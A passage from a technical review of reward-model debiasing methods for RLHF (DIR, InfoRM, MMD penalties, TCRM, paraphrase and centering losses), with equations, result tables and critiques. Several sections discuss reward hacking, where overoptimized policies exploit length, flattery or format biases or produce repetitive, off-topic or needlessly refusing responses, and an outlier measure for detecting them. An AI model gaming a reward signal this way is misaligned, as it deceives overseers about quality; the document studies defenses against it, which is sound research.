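4. The reward model then takes a training step on the preference loss plus λ times a measure of the estimator's success. This step changes the features so that the estimator does worse.
5. The cycle repeats with the next batch, so that the estimator can adapt to the new features.

The measure of success comes from a chain of two inequalities:

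$$I(\text{predicted preference};\, b) \ \le\ I(\Delta\phi;\, b) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b\,|\,\Delta\phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b'\,|\,\Delta\phi)\big]$$

The first inequality holds because the model computes its preference from the features, so the preference can't contain information about length that the features lack. In the second, $b'$ is the attribute of another pair, drawn at random, and the right-hand side is the *contrastive log-ratio upper bound* (CLUB). If the chosen response is longer in half of all pairs, an estimator that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 produces a bound of 1.10, while one that always gives it 0.5 produces a bound of zero.

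This second case shows that the right-hand side is an upper bound only when the estimator is good enough, since an estimator that learns nothing gives a bound of zero no matter how much the features reveal. The reward model could therefore lower its loss by storing length in a form that a two-layer network can't read. Training a new, more powerful estimator after the reward model is finished would test whether the information is gone.

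DIR also gives up part of the advantage of mutual information by reducing length to a two-way label, "longer" or "shorter". Li and colleagues did this because predicting an exact token count from the features is very hard. But if a reward model favored responses of 200 tokens, it would choose the longer response over one of 100 tokens and the shorter response over one of 300, and the label wouldn't reveal this preference.

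(The debiasing loss in the paper has a minus sign that would make training increase the bound instead of lowering it. The experiments show less bias, so this is probably a misprint.)

The penalty also pushes the reward model to be equally accurate on pairs where people chose the longer response and on pairs where they chose the shorter one, a consequence that Li and colleagues don't discuss. If $\Delta\phi$ contains no information about whether the chosen response is longer, the gap between the scores has the same distribution for both kinds of pair, so the accuracy must be the same too. A faithful model of human preferences need not be equally accurate on both, since one kind may be harder to judge.

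### DIR's results on length, sycophancy and format

Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models for three attributes, one at a time. For length, they used the Skywork comparisons, in which the chosen responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones. The plain model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation modestly, to 0.468, the lowest of all the methods they tried.

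DIR had a clearer effect on policies. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, a Llama policy trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per response, against 754 for the original policy, and won 54.3% of comparisons judged by a Qwen model. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which adjusts a chat policy's win rate for verbosity, the DIR policy scored 19.7%, against 13.2% for the policy trained with a popular open reward model.

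The same policy's average score on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. Three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so it probably learned to answer in a form that the benchmark accepts.

*Sycophancy* is the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. To create a measurable version, Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some responses in the HelpSteer3 dataset. They varied how many pairs contained the phrase and how often it appeared in the chosen response. They then tested the models on natural pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. These are the results with the phrase in 40% of the training pairs:

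| How often the phrase was in the chosen response | Plain loss, natural (%) | Plain loss, phrase added (%) | DIR, natural (%) | DIR, phrase added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86.0 | 88.9 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| 50% | 87.0 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| 70% | 84.4 | 82.6 | 87.4 | 88.6 |

DIR was more accurate everywhere, including on natural pairs, but accuracy doesn't quite measure whether the bias is gone. A model that ignored the phrase should be about equally accurate with and without it, provided that the two sets of pairs are equally hard. In the first row, where the phrase usually marked a rejected response, the accuracy gap between the two sets was 2.9 points for the plain model and 6.5 for DIR. DIR seems to have relied on the phrase more than the plain model did, though in a way that raises accuracy on this test.

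To test DIR on format bias, Li and colleagues added false comparisons to 71,600 real ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold type beat an otherwise identical plain one, and in 1.4%, a response formatted as a list beat an otherwise identical one without list formatting. These pairs made a reward model trained without DIR prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. It also raised accuracy on a filtered version of RewardBench by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three categories, but lowered it from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

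Training on the data without the format-biased examples also brought both rates close to 50%, but lowered accuracy in all four categories by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Such a large drop from removing false labels is surprising. Either the filter also removed useful comparisons, or results vary by several points between runs, which would also make DIR's gains on RewardBench less certain.

The penalties can interfere with each other. When the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs, mostly in chosen responses, the model with only a sycophancy penalty had 88.6% accuracy on tests that added the phrase to the rejected response. Adding a length penalty lowered this to 84.4%, close to the plain model's 82.6%. On RM-Bench, however, accuracy was 70.0% with both penalties and 68.4% with the length penalty alone. Li and colleagues describe this as a controlled trade-off, "not conflicting gradients", but they report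 no gradient measurements.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Li and colleagues trained the length version with seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1, most of the bias remained and the model behaved much like a plain one. At 1, the bias was substantially lower and RewardBench accuracy peaked. At 10, the bias was lowest, but accuracy dropped sharply. They call this over-correction and use λ = 1 in their main experiments.

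RM-Bench gives a different picture of the same two models:

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs (wrong answer more elaborate) | 47.9 | 64.4 |
| Normal pairs (both answers in the same style) | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| Easy pairs (right answer more elaborate) | 88.9 | 74.9 |
| Average of the three | 70.1 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty shifted accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones almost point for point, much as Wang, Donoway and Murfet found when they reweighted their training pairs. The difference between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41 points to 10, in the direction of the equal accuracy that a perfect penalty would require. (Li and colleagues report totals of 69.4% and 70.2%, which would be a small win for λ = 10, but averaging the three difficulty levels makes it a tie.)

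The two benchmarks disagree because they treat length differently. A model that ignores length loses nothing overall on RM-Bench, which balances its styles, but it can lose points on RewardBench, which has no such balance, wherever the better answers happen to be longer. Neither benchmark measures how much weight real users give to length. Normal pairs are probably the best measure of unintended damage because neither answer has an advantage in style, and the stronger penalty lowered the score on those pairs by 2.3 points.

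### The part of quality that goes with length

Removing a seemingly superficial attribute such as length can harm a reward model's judgment because length carries some real information about quality. A thorough answer takes more words than a careless one, and a penalty on length can't separate this information from the bias.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $\ell$ its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them. Suppose the reward model has learned quality correctly but also likes length for its own sake:

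$$r = q + a\,\ell$$

A penalty that removes all linear dependence on length leaves $q - \rho\,\ell$. The unwanted term $a\ell$ is gone, but so is $\rho\ell$, which was the part of quality that length could predict. The correlation of the corrected score with true quality is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Without any correction it would have been

$$\frac{1 + a\rho}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 + 2a\rho}}$$

The table gives the correlation of the score with true quality in each case.

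| Correlation of quality with length | Length removed completely | Bias left in, a = 0.5 | Bias left in, a = 1 | Bias left in, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Removing all length information helps when length predicts little about quality or when the bias is strong. In the bottom row, it is worse than leaving even a large bias uncorrected. These figures are for responses from a fixed distribution. A policy optimized against the biased score would write longer and longer responses, so the bias would do more harm than the table suggests.

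The ideal correction would subtract only $a\ell$. The developer would need to know $a$, which the comparisons often don't determine, just as they couldn't determine how much of the coefficient on detail was spurious in the earlier example. One way to measure $a$ would be to ask annotators to compare responses that differ only in padding.

Correcting for length can make a reward model less accurate in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that tested two remedies for length bias, balancing the lengths in the training data and using separate heads for length and quality. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the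 same trade-off for two other length corrections, which often reduced accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was longer and improved it where the preferred response was shorter.

Some newer methods correct for an attribute after training and leave the reward model's weights on quality unchanged, so they can apply different corrections to different data. *BiasReducer* (2026) first uses responses rewritten to be longer or shorter to find directions in the features that represent attributes such as length and confidence. For each new dataset, it then measures which attributes the scores depend on most and edits those dependencies without retraining. However, a strong dependence can reflect a preference that the users behind a dataset really hold, and BiasReducer might remove that too.

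### Penalties that match distributions

Another way to remove an attribute is to require the scores to have the same distribution whatever its value. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions that can be computed from samples. For a yes-or-no attribute, the penalty is the MMD between the scores of responses that have it and those that don't. For length, the method sorts responses into bins and adds up the MMD over all pairs of bins:

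$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$.

Li and colleagues object that this constraint is too strict and may flatten real differences between groups of responses. They describe the penalty as comparing chosen with rejected responses, but the formula in *Beyond Reward Hacking* compares bins of the unwanted attribute. Comparing chosen with rejected responses would be disastrous because it would push the model toward giving both the same scores. Comparing bins is less harmful, but it can still remove real differences in quality. Suppose long answers have an average quality of 2 and short ones an average of 1. To make the distributions match, the model has to take a point off every long answer relative to the short ones. A long answer of quality 2.4 then scores 1.4 and loses to a short answer of quality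 1.8.

DIR is open to the same criticism. Mutual information between a score and an attribute is zero exactly when the score has the same distribution for every value of the attribute, so at full strength the two penalties impose similar constraints. The main difference is that DIR compares responses to the same prompt. If some prompts call for long answers that deserve high scores, DIR allows those scores, whereas the binned penalty discourages them. Li and colleagues didn't compare the two methods experimentally because no public code for the MMD method was available.

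### InfoRM's information bottleneck

All of these methods need a list of unwanted attributes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a different approach and make information about the response expensive, whatever it concerns. Their InfoRM, which extends a method from 2024, passes the backbone's output through a narrow and noisy code of 128 or 256 numbers. For each response, an encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every number in the code. The model adds random noise accordingly, and a small network turns the result into a score. The loss is

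$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\,y^-\}} \text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, s^2)\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)$$

where β plays the part of the auxiliary weight λ. For a single number in the code, the KL term is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. It is zero if the number is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it grows as the number reveals more about the response. On average, the total is an upper bound on the mutual information between the response and its code. This arrangement is an *information bottleneck*.

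Training with an information bottleneck keeps a fact about the response only if the fact lowers the preference loss by more than the penalty for storing it. In an idealized case where the only thing to store about a pair is which response is longer, storing it takes at most 0.69 nats, a penalty of 0.07 at Miao and colleagues' preferred β of 0.1. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, knowing which one is longer lowers the preference loss by only 0.02, so the bottleneck drops that information. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, the loss falls by 0.19 and the bottleneck keeps it.

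This is the basis of Li and colleagues' objection to InfoRM. The bottleneck removes information that is irrelevant to the labels, but a bias in the labels is relevant to them by definition. The more consistently annotators favor a superficial attribute, the more likely it is to survive. Raising β far enough would remove the attribute, but also any real aspect of quality that predicts the labels less well.

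Compression improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Miao and colleagues trained reward models on four backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and InfoRM beat the plain reward model by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench. On test data from the same source as the training data, the differences were mostly below half a point in either direction. The gains on RM-Bench were only 0.4 to 1.2 points, but the overall score can't show whether reliance on style fell, because losses on easy pairs could cancel gains on hard ones.

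They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The table shows how often the InfoRM policy won and lost against policies trained with a plain reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Backbone | Helpful prompts, plain | Helpful prompts, plain with KL penalty | Harmless prompts, plain | Harmless prompts, plain with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
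| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

Comparing InfoRM only with the plain reward model overstates InfoRM's advantage, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With that penalty, the plain reward model did worse than InfoRM on helpful prompts but about as well on "harmless" prompts (which test whether a policy avoids causing harm), and it beat InfoRM with Qwen. Miao and colleagues also report that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with the plain reward model, even though InfoRM was not trained on length labels.

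### Reward-hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues found that bad responses from an overoptimized policy are outliers in InfoRM's compressed code. They had GPT-4 mark responses written after reinforcement learning as *reward-hacked* if they were severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or went off topic. In plots of the codes, the marked responses lay far from the cluster of responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, while the unmarked ones lay close to it. This held for all four backbones on 15 datasets.

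To measure how far a response is from the cluster, they use the *Mahalanobis distance*. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes before reinforcement learning, a response with code $s$ has the distance

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu_0)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the cluster's center relative to the cluster's spread in each direction. Suppose the code has two numbers that vary independently around (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the center, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The second point is much more unusual because ordinary responses vary little in that direction. Neither Euclidean distance nor the angle between codes separated the hacked responses as well as Mahalanobis distance did.

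If the original codes follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. In the two-number example, the p-values are 0.61 and 0.0003. Miao and colleagues call the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01 the Mahalanobis outlier probability. During training against a plain reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. With InfoRM, it stayed low when β was at least 0.1 and rose late in training when β was smaller. The share can therefore help a developer choose β or decide when to stop training. With the plain reward model, using it to stop early produced a better policy than using a KL penalty.

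They also tried subtracting the distance from the reward during reinforcement learning. With this extra penalty, InfoRM's policy beat the policy trained with the plain reward model and a KL penalty on harmless prompts for all four backbones, including Qwen, where it won 33.9% of comparisons and lost 27.1%.

The outlier measure is a limited test of whether preferences are distorted. GPT-4's three criteria cover crude failures. A response that is polished, a little too long and slightly worse than a plainer one meets none of them, and these experiments give no evidence that it would be an outlier. The distance measures only how much a response differs from the policy's earlier responses, so it would also flag a new and better way of answering. It is also limited to the features that the bottleneck kept. In the plain reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses,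 so a developer has to train an InfoRM model to use the measure.

### Known biases, unknown biases and guarantees

Miao and colleagues raise the opposite objection from Li and colleagues. They argue that when a method corrects a specific bias such as length, the reward model can still overfit every other accidental pattern in the data. Developers can't label a bias that nobody has noticed, and under optimization the reward model's reliance may also shift from a corrected feature to an uncorrected one.

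Li and colleagues' sycophancy test compares the two approaches by inserting a fixed phrase into responses. When 80% of pairs contained the phrase, mostly in the chosen response, accuracy with the phrase added to the rejected response was 79.7% for the plain model, 84.0% for InfoRM and 86.2% for DIR. InfoRM achieved two-thirds of DIR's improvement over the plain model without the unwanted attribute being specified. In one milder setting it beat DIR, by 86.6% to 85.1%. The test suits DIR, though, because the experimenters inserted the phrase themselves. They could label it perfectly and it had no connection with quality, neither of which is true of length, tone or level of detail.

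Could a method remove a bias and provably keep everything else? Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. They suppose that hidden variables generate the text, and that these fall into two groups. The *spurious* variables depend on a measured attribute $S$, such as length, and the *bias-free* ones are independent of it. Their first theorem states that a model which matches the joint distribution of text and attribute can recover the bias-free variables, up to a reversible transformation that loses no information. It needs two main assumptions:

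- The text determines the hidden variables uniquely.
- Changing $S$ changes the probability of every event that involves the spurious variables, for at least two values of $S$.

The theorem guarantees that a reward model can keep all the information that is independent of length. It defines everything else as spurious, including thoroughness, because thorough answers are longer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the aspects of quality that are related to length, which are the ones a length penalty puts at risk.

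The method trains a network that compresses each text into two sets of variables and reconstructs the text from them, with a penalty that keeps one set independent of $S$. A small reward model then learns from that set alone. Ng and colleagues tested it with BERT, a small language model from 2018, on data with artificial biases. In a sycophancy test, they varied how often an agreeing phrase appeared with the right answer. The lowest accuracy across these conditions was 63% for their method, 54% for the MMD penalty and 47% for a plain reward model. In a test where product reviews mentioned color if they were positive and size if they were negative, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. Random scores reached 49% in both tests. The new method is clearly more stable, but 60% is a poor result for a language model choosing between "positive" and "negative", so the compression must have removed a lot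 of useful information.

Their second theorem does not require naming the bias. It considers several annotators, each judging by some subset of the hidden variables, and recovers the variables they all share. These match the bias-free ones only if every annotator cares about every real aspect of quality and no spurious variable influences all annotators. The theorem also assumes that each annotator's reward is linear in the variables and that annotators' weights vary enough. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named attribute.

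The condition on shared biases fits some cases much better than others. Bullet points can be identified as a matter of taste when some annotators like them and others dislike them or don't care. But if every annotator is a little more impressed by a longer answer, then under the theorem, length counts as something people truly value.

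## Penalties that require similar scores for similar inputs

A reward model's score can jump when only a few words of a response change. Some developers treat such jumps as noise and add a loss that penalizes them. Unlike a length penalty, which targets one attribute, this loss applies to pairs of inputs that should get similar scores, such as a response and its paraphrase. But one word can matter a great deal. "Mixing bleach and ammonia is safe" and "Mixing bleach and ammonia is not safe" differ by one word, and the first could get someone killed. A penalty on score differences can therefore erase differences that people care about. Penalties that only center the scores carry less of this risk, because preference comparisons don't determine where the center is.

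### Smooth scores from token to token

A reward model can output a score after every token of a response, but the usual training uses only the last one, and the earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained the earlier scores too. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), aims for a score after each token that equals the expected final score, given the text so far. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score. TCRM adds two penalties to the preference loss, smoothness with weight 0.1 and lookahead with weight 0.01:

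$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{SG}[r_k]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{SG}[r_K]\big)^2$$

SG stands for *stop-gradient*, which makes the optimizer treat the score in brackets as a fixed number.

Suppose a four-token answer is right until its last token makes it wrong. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 place the error at that token, and the smoothness penalty, which sums the squared differences between adjacent scores, is 4. Spreading the same drop evenly, as 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, reduces the penalty to 1.33. An optimizer that could adjust all the scores together would therefore spread the error over correct tokens. It would also raise the final score, which is used to rank responses. At weight 0.1, the penalty pushes the −1 up with a gradient of 0.4, while the preference loss pushes it down with a gradient of only 0.27 once the model ranks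 the pair correctly by a point.

With the stop-gradient, the penalty pulls each score toward the next one, but not the reverse. If the model were trained only on this answer, all four scores would end up at −1. But each score depends only on the tokens so far, and the same opening may end well in other responses. If half of the continuations finish at 1 and half at −1, the best score for the opening is 0, and the last token still changes the score by a full point.

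Nikulkov's lemma generalizes this. Take the final score as given, work backward, and let each score minimize its expected squared distance to the next. Each score then equals the expected final score given the text so far. Such scores can jump as sharply as the evidence does. Minimizing all the squared differences jointly gives a different answer:

$$r_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_{k-1} + \mathbb{E}[\,r_{k+1} \mid \text{text so far}\,]\big)$$

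Here each score lags behind the evidence. Suppose the second of three tokens decides whether the answer is right, and right and wrong answers are equally common. For a wrong answer, the expected final score after each token is 0, −1, −1. Joint minimization instead gives 0, −0.5, −1, so half of the drop comes one token late.

The lemma assumes that every step reaches its exact minimum, but in a real model the same weights produce all the scores, so training the early scores can still change the final one. It also takes the final score as the target. If that score overrates long answers, the earlier scores will predict the overrating.

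### What temporal smoothness costs

Nikulkov trained the models on 90% of the Skywork comparisons and tested them on the rest. Middle accuracy is how often the score halfway through each response already picks the eventual winner. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one penalty at a time:

| Weight | Smoothness, final accuracy (%) | Smoothness, middle accuracy (%) | Lookahead, final accuracy (%) | Lookahead, middle accuracy (%) |
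|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 53.4 | 92.6 | 53.4 |
| 0.01 | 92.4 | 55.3 | 92.7 | 77.9 |
| 0.1 | 92.4 | 61.1 | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 91.9 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 65.4 |

At a smoothness weight of 10, final accuracy fell to 87.3%. Combining the two penalties at small weights worked best, with 92.5% final and 84.7% middle accuracy. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combination raised middle accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% and left final accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.6%.

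That last result may reflect the test data. If half a response is usually enough to identify the winner, the two responses probably differ in their whole approach and seldom in just one late mistake. The test set would then contain few cases where smoothing does harm.

The evidence for the stop-gradient is contradictory. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster without it, but in the published lookahead results at weight 1, final accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. Swapped table labels could explain the discrepancy. Nikulkov makes the same claim about the smoothness penalty, where blurring is the concern, but gives no numbers.

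Other results suggest that TCRM can still detect a sudden error. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 in place of an 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a TCRM model trained on mathematics scored 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method that learns only from final outcomes (43.2). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step-by-step labels scored 73.5, so TCRM still misplaces or misses many errors.

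Mathematics is also where blurring should hurt a final score first, since one wrong digit can decide a comparison. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, TCRM beat the plain reward model with four of six backbones, but lost by 4.9 points with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 10.9 with the 1.7-billion one. The damage is not consistent, though these losses are large enough to need explaining.

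Nikulkov also tested whether the intermediate scores match the expected final scores, and found that they do only approximately. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the model's scores responded too weakly to the text so far. Too much smoothing would produce this pattern, but so would a model that misses information.

The practical benefit was a 27% cut in peak memory and a 19% cut in time per training step, because a frozen TCRM model can both supply the final reward and predict it from an unfinished response. PPO normally trains a separate value model to make that prediction. Policy quality was tested with a variant that has a small trainable adapter, which saved the memory but not the time. An LLM judge preferred the TCRM policy in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3%, so there is no sign that smoother scores made the reward a better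 target.

### Consistency that depends on the next token

A uniform smoothness penalty treats predictable and surprising tokens alike. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, weight the penalty by how likely a language model, the *generator*, is to write the next token. Their reasoning starts from the same idea of an expected score. If the next token has probability $p$, then

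$$r(\text{text so far}) = p\;r(\text{text with this token}) + (1-p)\;\bar r(\text{text with any other token})$$

With scores between 0 and 1, adding a token with probability $p$ can change the score by at most $1-p$. A token with probability 0.95 can change the score by at most 0.05, and one with probability 0.1 by up to 0.9, so a surprising "not" can still change the score a lot.

The actual loss applies this argument indirectly. It labels every partial response as chosen or rejected, to match the full response, and trains the model to predict that label. It weights each partial response's loss by the token probability times the model's confidence in the correct label for the neighboring partial response. In a chosen response with a token probability of $p=0.9$, a neighbor that scores 0.8 gives a weight of 0.72, and one that scores 0.2 gives 0.18.

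Zhou and colleagues added the loss to GRM, the reward model with a text-generation loss, and trained Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons.

| Added to GRM | RewardBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 |
| Plain penalty on differences between adjacent scores | 73.3 |
| Labels on partial responses, weighted by token probability only | 73.5 |
| Labels on partial responses, weighted by neighbor's score only | 75.2 |
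| Labels on partial responses, with both weights | 75.8 |

Requiring adjacent scores to be similar had almost no effect by itself. Most of the gain came from using the neighbor weights to spread the labels through the response. The token probabilities, which are central to the theory, added 0.6 points. The full gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the difference between this GRM baseline and the 69.5% that Yang and colleagues reported for theirs.

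Policies trained with the two reward models had nearly equal gold scores, 0.678 for the new model and 0.676 for GRM. The clearest benefit was in picking the best of 16 of a Llama model's solutions to mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 50.0%.

The assumption fails when the generator assigns high probability to a wrong continuation. For example, it might give "safe" a probability of 0.95 after "Mixing bleach and ammonia is". The loss then ties the unfinished sentence's score closely to that of the dangerous completed sentence, although a more accurate model would have finished it correctly. The equation holds only for text that the generator itself would write. Zhou and colleagues' preference data came from many models, and they approximated this mixture of models with one fine-tuned generator.

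Such scores are hard to judge by eye, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. In a response about dealing with people who disagree, replacing "respect" with "ignore" lowered the score only slightly, and "cruel" later lowered it more sharply. They consider this scoring nuanced, but the larger drop could also be a late penalty for a response that had already gone wrong.

### Paraphrases

For Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, the similar inputs are a response $y$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$. Their main loss fits human ratings $s$ from HelpSteer2 instead of comparisons:

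$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big], \qquad \alpha = 10$$

The model was tested on RewardBench questions, both in their original form and after 28 kinds of change that should not affect which response is better, such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrasing.

| Accuracy (%) | Original, no penalty | Original, with penalty | Changed, no penalty | Changed, with penalty |
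|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on difficult chat when inputs were changed, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original inputs. In the safety category, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 even though the model got worse on both the original and changed inputs. A smaller drop is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless accuracy on the changed inputs also rises, as it did in the other three categories.

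Some of the accuracy lost on the original questions may have been worth losing. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, right answers always appear in a box and wrong ones under a heading, so a model can score well by recognizing the format. This reasoning does not apply to the accuracy lost on safety questions.

Training on paraphrases did surprisingly little to reduce the accuracy lost to paraphrasing where details matter most. The loss fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points on difficult chat, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points on reasoning.

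The penalty does harm when the paraphrase changes the meaning, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it never does. For example, people might rate "Mixing bleach and ammonia is not safe" at 4, and the paraphrasing model might drop the "not". The false sentence has no rating, so the training loss is zero when both sentences score 4, and the distortion goes undetected. If the data included a rating of 0 for the false sentence, the true and false sentences would score about 2.1 and 1.9, because the penalty is weighted ten times as heavily as each rating.

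According to an LLM judge, the regularized model still selected better responses than the ordinary one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases.

### Nearby states and transformed images

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to robots and simple control tasks. Their reward model scores a camera image by its similarity to a text description of the goal. They first trained it partway on the true reward, then fine-tuned it with only a consistency loss and no preference labels.

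One of their losses is *Lipschitz regularization*, which is meant to limit how fast the reward changes as the state changes. For rewards $\tilde r$ and states $\tilde s$, each divided by its average over a stretch of time, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Lip}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{|\tilde r_i - \tilde r_j|}{\|\tilde s_i - \tilde s_j\| + \epsilon} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This is stricter than the name suggests, because it also penalizes rewards that change too little. A robot hand 10 centimeters left of its target deserves the same reward as one 10 centimeters to the right, but the two positions are 20 centimeters apart, so the loss would push their rewards apart. Koussios and colleagues did not use it for that task.

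Their other loss requires similar rewards for transformed images. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a mirror image shows an equally good state. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, the mirror image puts the car on the wrong side, and the assumption is false. The loss also has a term that language-based consistency penalties in this section lack:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = \beta\,\text{std}(\text{rewards of equivalent images}) - (1-\beta)\,\text{std}(\text{rewards of contrasting images})$$

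The standard deviation (std) in each term also includes the original image's reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second term separates the rewards of contrasting images, such as one with the pole upside down, so the model can't satisfy the loss by giving every image the same reward. Performance got worse when either term had less weight. A text version could keep rewards similar for paraphrases and different for a sentence and its negation.

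Koussios and colleagues measured the distance to the true reward with EPIC, which is zero if two reward functions differ only in ways that don't affect optimal behavior. The loss reduced this distance from 0.43 to 0.28 on CartPole and from 0.31 to 0.23 on MountainCar, with smaller improvements on two robot tasks. These are good results for a loss that needs no labels, but the researchers knew the true reward in every task and chose a loss whose assumption fit it. A developer modeling human preferences doesn't have a known true reward to guide that choice.

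### Centering the scores

*Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization* asks for much less. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the squared average of all scores in a training batch of $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{center}} = \left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\right)^2$$

Like the centering penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, this penalty can reach zero through a shift in the scores that changes no preference. A paraphrase penalty compares two responses to the same prompt, so such a shift doesn't reduce it. The model can lower that penalty only by changing a score difference that annotators could have judged. TCRM's penalties pose less risk of distorting preferences because its stop-gradient lets them act directly only on scores for unfinished responses, which, like the shift, the comparisons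 don't determine.

Hong and colleagues explain their penalty differently, as a way to limit extreme scores, but the formula doesn't support this. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty, while a pair with scores of 1.5 and 0.5 does. The gradient they print would shrink extreme scores because it is proportional to each response's own score, but it is the gradient of a different penalty, on the sum of squared scores. If their code used that gradient, the method would also narrow the gaps between responses' scores.

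Their results on RM-Bench show that something more than the center changed:

| λ | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
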